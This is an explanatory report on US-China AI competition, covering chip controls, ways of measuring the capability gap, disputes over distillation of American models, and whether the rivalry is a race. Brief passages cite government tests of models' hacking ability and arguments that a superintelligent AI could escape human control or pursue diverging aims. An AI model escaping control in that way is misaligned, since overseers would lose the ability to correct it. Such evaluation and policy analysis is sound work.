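# US-China competition in AI: national security, economic rivalry and the trade-off between innovation and safety

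## What the two countries compete over and who is ahead

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their companies compete to develop the strongest models, secure the chips those models run on, and win users at home and abroad. Both governments try to influence the outcome. Since October 2022, Washington has limited China's access to advanced chips through export controls, which forbid selling certain goods, software or services abroad without a government licence. Beijing has backed domestic chipmakers and pushed companies to use AI across the economy.

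Officials and companies frame this competition in three ways, each of which emphasizes different stakes and so makes different policies look sensible. In the national security frame, AI gives armies, spies and hackers new powers, and a country that falls behind is at the mercy of the one in front. In the economic frame, AI is an industry like aircraft or cars, only larger, and the two countries compete for its customers and profits. In the innovation and safety frame, caution takes time, and a rival can catch up while a developer is testing.

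All of them depend on some belief about who is ahead and by how much, which people tend to state with more confidence than the measurements justify.

### The technology stack and the main actors

An AI system is built in layers, which engineers call a technology stack, with chips at the bottom, followed by data centres, models and applications. The American advantage is widest near the bottom and narrows towards the top, but much of the bottom is located outside America, which greatly complicates that advantage.

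Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that most leading developers use to train their models. TSMC manufactures these chips in Taiwan using ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that makes the most advanced of these machines. American control over the supply of chips therefore depends on the cooperation of other governments. China's nearest equivalents are Huawei and Cambricon, which design AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures chips.

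The state-run Global Times has published a fairly candid account of where the two countries stand. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) reported that SMIC could process about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, measured in eight-inch wafers, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. The total covers every kind of chip that SMIC makes, not only AI processors. One analyst told the paper that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks (running a finished model). Training a new model is more demanding. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck and said that the gap between the two countries' top models "could persist for quite some time".

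Data centres house the chips that provide compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI models. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues surveyed AI supercomputers in early 2025 and found that about 75 per cent of the capacity they could identify was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though they could identify only a small part of the world's total. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the best chips, and its own are awkward to use. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research institute for telecommunications, complained in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that domestic chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each. Some Chinese developers have got round the shortage by remotely renting chips in other countries instead of importing them, though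 a US rule of November 2026 restricts that too.

The next layer is the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the American developers, ahead of xAI and Meta. DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer, but no longer the only strong one. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) makes GLM, and ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax and StepFun also have their own models. Some of these companies are still small. Z.ai, founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, although investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026.

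American developers mostly keep their best models closed and sell access, while most Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 models that other developers had derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey, gives a rough sense of each country's weight at this level. In the 2026 edition, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), the United States has 50 leading models to China's 30, and $285.9 billion of private investment. China leads in publications, with 41 per cent of the top papers, and in robots. Its strength in applications comes partly from its large number of users. According to Tao, China's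 internet registry put the number of people there who had tried generative AI by mid-2026 at over 700 million.

In Washington, the Commerce Department matters most. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes the chip rules, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, including Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The intelligence and security agencies deal with spying. In Beijing, the Ministry of Commerce responds to American trade measures, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services. Several agencies often sign industrial plans jointly. Eight signed the January 2026 package on AI in manufacturing.

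### Four ways to measure a lead

Saying how far ahead one country is means little without saying how the lead is measured. Analysts use four measures: the delay in months between comparable models, scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI), compute, and adoption (how widely AI is used in an economy).

To measure delay, an analyst takes a new Chinese model, finds the older American model that matches it, and counts the months between the two release dates. The hard part is deciding what counts as a match. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI borrows a method from psychology called item response theory, which examiners devised to compare students who sit different questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

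p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the test results and rescales them so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) arrived at about 800 points for the Chinese model and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That difference multiplies the odds by about fourteen. Put another way, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that are an even bet for V4 Pro.

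Percentage gaps on benchmarks are easy to state but hard to interpret. The most quoted figures, now out of date, come from Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which put the best American model 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. The scores came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Chinese models really were catching up, as DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed. But the zero on the scale is arbitrary, so adding a thousand points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing any votes. At the scores of early 2025, a gap of 1.7 per cent meant that voters preferred the American model in about 53 contests out of 100.

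Several organizations have made more recent estimates. CAISI followed its DeepSeek report with *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, tracks the gap as a percentage.

| Source | What it compares | Date | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
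| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | July 2026 | About 6 months; about 4 in hacking tasks |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
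| Stanford AI Index, in Caixin Global | Best Chinese and best US models | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Best Chinese and best US models | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |

The comparisons of open-weight with closed models are evidence of China's progress only because Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models. They would miss any better model that a Chinese company kept closed.

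### Why the measures disagree

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation shows how the same models can be described as 3 per cent apart or as eight months apart, which is a long time in this field. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On three mathematics tests drawn from student competitions, the two were within three points of each other. When every good model scores 90 per cent or more, there is little room for a lead to show. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose answers are also not public, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

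The measured gap depends a great deal on who picks the tests. DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with models about eight months old. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result, so the dispute is not mainly about honesty. DeepSeek chose tests on which its model does well, as developers everywhere do. CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included tests that no developer could have trained on.

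CAISI answers to officials who have their own preference about which country is ahead. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced through NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's figures deserve more weight than a developer's own, because the centre publishes its scores and method, and its July 2026 finding on GLM-5.2 was less favourable to the United States than its May finding.

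Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, set off the sharpest argument so far over whether China has caught up with the US. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had, and there was reasonable evidence for his view. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only the two newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Results on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks were roughly similar. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and ahead of Fable 5 on 12.

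But a week after the release, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. One task in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The testers called these results preliminary. The results cover only hacking, so they do not refute Fedasiuk on coding or office work, but they fit UK AISI's earlier finding that the delay grows somewhat when the task is long and the model has to work through it alone.

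Comparing release dates can understate the American lead, because American developers sometimes hold back finished models. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The releases were about two months apart, but Anthropic was already running a much stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only weeks before releasing it. The commenter therefore put the true gap closer to six months. The gap also looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one, so people can get a more dramatic figure by choosing when to compare.

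The American lead over China is far larger in compute than on any benchmark. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek released V3.1 two weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly eighteen times the 3.6 × 10²⁴ for V3.1, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The benchmark gap is smaller partly because developers with fewer chips work harder at using them well, which is the subject of Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. These developers still have less compute for running experiments and serving customers.

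China leads on at least one measure of adoption. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, publishes how much text each model handles. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model there in the 30 days to early October 2026, with about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and that a Z.ai model came third. However, OpenRouter's customers shop around on price, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Not every capable Chinese model is widely used, either. CAISI found that people downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a tenth as often in the month after its release in late 2025 as they had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 in its first month.

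Measurements up to July 2026 suggest that Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind American ones in general capability. Eight months is the safer estimate for unfamiliar problems and long tasks, while the two countries are close to level on ordinary exam-style benchmarks. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. That may be true of a particular model at a particular moment, but no independent test in the table supports it as an average.

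It is less clear which way the gap is moving. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, before the figure of about 3 per cent in October. By late November, the outlook for China had worsened. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a possible delay of up to nine months, and Tao relayed a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. These forecasts rest on American efforts to cut off chips and to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models.

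### How a lead leaks away

Much of a lead in AI is knowledge, which is hard to keep in one country. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and any developer in China could read the paper. DeepSeek has since published methods that American developers study. Releasing a model's weights shares even more than publishing a paper, because rivals get the trained model itself.

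Researchers also carry knowledge between the two countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found in 2022 that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in China, about as many as in the United States. Any of them can return to China. American officials have also accused China for decades of using hackers and company insiders to steal technology, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets from the company.

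The dominant route in 2026 was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer asks the stronger "teacher" questions, keeps the good answers and trains a "student" to imitate them. In a few steps, the student gains abilities that were expensive to develop in the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make small, cheap versions for customers, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build rival systems, and Anthropic does not sell access to its models in China at all.

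Chinese researchers can use a fairly small set of answers from a US model to train a Chinese one, as a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents suggests (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams because they pay for one expensive query and can then reuse the answer as often as they like.

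The accusations made in 2026 are on a much larger scale. In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, technical records and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

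The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In April, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They did not claim that Beijing had ordered it, but according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), they thought the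 Chinese government likely knew and had tacitly encouraged it.

China's response came mostly from the state. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. It accused Washington of turning a normal commercial practice into a political charge to protect a monopoly in computing power and data, and promised countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies. Chinese officials were softer in private, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. When American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no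 commitments. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations defended them, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also narrowed the gap, along with distillation.

The charge of double standards has some merit, because American developers trained their own models on other people's books, articles and pictures, and are fighting lawsuits over it. But the ministry's comparison is weaker in one respect, since Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to use, whereas the conduct Anthropic describes involved false accounts and a service closed to Chinese customers. Whether that conduct is legally theft is a separate question, and distillation itself is not illegal.

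How much of China's progress came from distillation matters more to the question of who is ahead than whether distillation is legal. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Anthropic argues that much of China's progress came from American models, and that people are wrong to read that progress as proof that chip controls fail. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports chip controls, so it has reasons to like this conclusion. Its counts of exchanges also don't show how much the answers added to the Chinese companies' models, which nobody outside those companies knows. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, still takes a good deal of compute, and cannot start until the model being copied exists. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work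 and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

A better test of how much distillation helps Chinese developers began in the autumn of 2026, once American companies had become better at blocking it. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), blamed the delay partly on the new safeguards. This is some evidence that distillation had helped materially, but it comes from a single unnamed source. The same person said that the November rule on overseas data centres could push GLM-5.5 into 2027, which makes the effect of the safeguards harder to isolate. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models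 three to four times the size.

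## Whether it is a race, and towards what

A delay of four to eight months could be decisive if the first country to reach some milestone wins for good, but it matters much less if both countries will be building, selling and using AI for decades. American officials use the word "race" for both situations, and some call it an arms race. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says in a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a think-tank podcast. People use "race" for at least four kinds of rivalry, and a policy that suits one can do harm in another.

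### Four kinds of rivalry

In an arms race, rival states build up their forces because each fears the other's. Political scientists usually explain this through the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants war, because neither can be sure what the other's weapons are for.

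A mistaken belief that a rival is ahead can feed an arms race. In the late 1950s, US Air Force analysts and politicians including John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, far more than the United States. Satellites then photographed the launch sites, and in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still built about 1,000 land-based missiles during the 1960s, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more.

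People who describe AI competition as a race with a finish line usually place that line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people, or at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. They fear that arriving second would be worth little, because whoever gets there first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good.

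The race to the Moon had an unusually clear finish line. Kennedy announced in May 1961 that Americans would land there by the end of the decade, and they did so in July 1969. The United States gained prestige rather than lasting control of space, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by the mid-1970s. The Soviet case shows that a government can join a race its rival has declared without admitting it, so its speeches are an unreliable guide to its intentions. Moscow approved a crewed landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy's announcement, kept the programme secret, and then denied for two decades that it had been competing.

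Electrification was a technology competition that had no end point and that no country won. Thomas Edison opened his first large New York power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899, and just over half in 1919. Adoption was slow partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit. Countries that used electricity widely grew richer, and latecomers could still catch up. Governments still have reason to care about their position in such a competition, because relying on a rival's equipment is risky. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, told Brookings that the United States had rolled out 5G mobile networks widely, but security officials still despaired at depending on hardware made elsewhere.

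In ordinary market rivalry, the stakes are sales and profits. Edison and George Westinghouse fought over direct and alternating current without putting their country's independence at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers in much the same way, as do Alibaba and Tencent. A cheap Chinese model takes some sales from American developers but saves money for American businesses that use it.

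These rivalries differ in what one side would do if the other stopped. In an arms race, it could stop too, and would welcome the chance. In a race with a finish line, it would continue until it won. In an open-ended technology competition, a country would keep putting AI into its factories and hospitals, because most of the benefit doesn't depend on being ahead. In a commercial rivalry, the remaining company would probably raise its prices.

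Some simple arithmetic, with made-up numbers, shows why the difference between an arms race and a finish line matters. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, a race between both sides at 1, and holding back while the other side races at 0. It thinks there is a probability *p* that the other side will hold back, so restraint is worth 3*p* on average. If racing alone is worth 2, then racing is worth

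2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

and restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. But if racing alone is worth 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which beats 3*p* whatever the value of *p*.

With the smaller prize, the government's decision to race depends on what it believes about its rival, so an alarming story can start a race that neither side wanted. With the larger prize, the government races whatever it believes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute that winning would be worth so much. They argue that a country racing to superintelligence could lose control of it, and that this risk reduces the value of racing alone.

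### Whether AI is an arms race

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" is the wrong term for military competition in AI. Scholars use it for rivals whose military spending or forces grow unusually fast, but AI accounted for less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He also described AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to the combustion engine than to a missile. He did warn that armed forces afraid of falling behind might put AI systems into use before testing them properly.

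More recent figures partly support him. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Growth of about 30 per cent a year is fast enough for an arms race, but the 2024 total was still only about 0.2 per cent of a budget above $800 billion. China also has military AI programmes. In a 2019 white paper, its government described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated in 2021, from published purchasing records, that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The true figure may be much higher, since armies don't publish all their purchases.

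A spending test is weak because much of AI's military value now comes from civilian models. A company that trains a better coding model also makes it better at hacking, and none of the cost shows up in a defence budget. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which of them is stronger. *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that talk of a race encourages officials to read even defensive steps as offensive, and that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. The security dilemma can therefore operate even when no unusual military build-up is visible. "Arms race" is a poor description of what the two governments have bought so far, but they could slide into one.

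### Who spread the race story

The story of an AI race started from China's own ambitions. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and three co-authors, traces how Americans interpreted that goal. One of the co-authors also told the history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Soon after the plan came out, Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

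The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. The New Yorker, which reported the exchange, quoted an official who later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg used the threat of Chinese competition defensively when he testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if Washington restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

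The idea of an AI race with China gained official standing in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the people behind the export controls of October 2022. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general worry about misuse of advanced AI turned, in 2021 and 2022, into a worry that China would reach AGI first. By 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

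The Trump administration kept calling the competition a "race" but changed its goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". That is a competition over technology, or even market share. Companies can therefore use the same race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tight chip controls because China might otherwise build powerful AI first, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

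Transformer lists what some of the story's promoters gained. Palantir, a data company whose chief executive told audiences that either America or its adversaries would own AI, won up to $10 billion in defence contracts. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, won a $249 million defence contract. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, to support requests including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. Other companies have cited China to oppose safety legislation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues more broadly that American AI companies win government patronage when economic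 and security goals merge.

These gains give the promoters a motive but don't make the story false. Palantir might have won its contracts anyway, and the article acknowledges that some of the promoters are sincere. The promoters also include people with little to sell. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research organizations whose work influenced Biden's officials. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

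Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has tried to measure how people talk about AI competition. For its paper *Mainframes*, CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles, published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, for descriptions of AI as a contest, including arms races, "Sputnik moments" and battles for talent. It then sorted each description by whether the writer was explaining the state of the world, urging a change or criticizing the contest framing itself.

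The number of articles describing AI this way grew, but as a share of all AI articles it peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan. Articles most often used the frame to explain. The Americans who most often used it to urge a change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department, which fits the history above, and the foreigners came from the French and Russian governments. But the sample contains nothing in Chinese and ends three years before ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how Americans and Europeans talked about AI than of who began the rivalry.

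### What China is aiming for

China's main AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which the government announced in 2024 and expanded in August 2025. It aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The blueprint contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests that officials have something like electrification in mind. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously and want it everywhere but are not organizing themselves around a single breakthrough.

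In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. A commenter in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* objected that the same Chinese phrase had been in AI plans since 2017, and that "general-purpose AI" may be a better translation. Both can be right, because the earlier uses were in plans for AI, while the Five-Year Plan sets priorities for the whole bureaucracy.

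Even so, the clause is only one of about 30 mentions of AI in the plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's close reading of the text, notes that "exploring pathways" commits the government to neither a date nor a method. Most of the other wording repeats the AI+ policy. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in Caixin Global, calls the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country with seven of the world's 28 smartest language models.

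Wording is weak evidence, as the Soviet Moon programme shows. Compute is better evidence, because a state project to build AGI the way American companies are trying to would need enormous numbers of chips in a few places, which would be hard to hide. Nobody has reported the Chinese government pooling compute on that scale. Chinese developers have also raised relatively little money. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in funding rounds and its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this could reflect China's limited resources as much as its aims. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute wouldn't make sense for developers with fewer advanced chips and less capital. The bet might make more sense if the shortage eased.

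Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Later that year, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported proposals to use China's "national system" to mobilize resources for AI. The Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to end reliance on foreign technology, including chips. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute, writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology", which seems to weaken the comparison with electricity a little. This evidence points to a determined national effort, above all on chips, but it doesn't show that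 the government is trying to reach AGI before the Americans.

Official language shifted during 2026. Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, and in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) read his presence as a push to make AI a pillar of geopolitical strategy. In September, Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Xi had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry was more guarded in public, saying only that it respected the change and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The change of vocabulary at the summit may be little more than politeness.

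An article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, is harder to dismiss. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned in November that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims diverge from what people expect, and that humanity might not survive it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no comparably authoritative outlet had written about existential risk in stronger terms. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build the next generation of AI. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the approach "a very plain idea".

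A leadership that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has more reason to fear that America will reach one first, but also more reason to want limits on everyone. The Qiushi article contains no call to slow down, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

### A fiction that could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the most direct case against the race story in his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the idea of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke accepted that rivalry in AI was inevitable for now, but argued that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using a Chinese competitor as the justification. They also said that most of Beijing's influential policy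 advisers doubted that AGI was close.

He calls the fiction dangerous because people may act on it. If American officials believe that China is racing, they cut off its supply of chips and avoid cooperating on safety. Chinese officials then conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back, and invest heavily in their own chips and models. Americans take this as proof that they were right. As with the missile gap, a mistaken belief about a rival could drive a real race, this time towards AGI.

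Parts of this process are already visible. The first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, declared a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai told Samm Sacks, an American researcher, that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. An article in Study Times, the journal of the Central Party School, justified Beijing's promised "extraordinary measures" on self-reliance partly by pointing to the American CHIPS and Science Act. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls American controls and China's responses a "snowball effect".

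Edelman may have the best reply. He agrees that "race" is too simple and that American politicians often use it to justify what they wanted to do anyway. But he thinks the race is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where a political and economic imperative drives it. The dates give him some support. In 2015 Beijing launched Made in China 2025, a programme aimed at self-reliance in chips and other advanced industries, and in 2017 it published its national AI plan. Both came years before Washington restricted chip exports or worried much about AGI, so American rhetoric may have intensified China's drive but cannot have created it.

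A hawk could add that intentions change faster than capabilities. A government that wants AI in every factory ends up with engineers, data centres and models only months behind the best, and it can use them for something else if its leaders change their minds. Aschenbrenner predicted such a change in 2024, when he said the Chinese Communist Party would realise how important AGI is.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has the stronger case on the narrow question. The public evidence shows the Chinese state competing hard in an open-ended technology competition, and the companies closest to a race to AGI are mostly American. But his thesis explains the rivalry's origins less well, and it will date quickly, since some of his evidence on what Chinese advisers believe is from 2025. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race to a finish line either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly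 loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200. In October 2026, they still saw no public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they thought it might feel compelled to try if Americans kept insisting that the race had begun.

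## The national security argument for staying ahead

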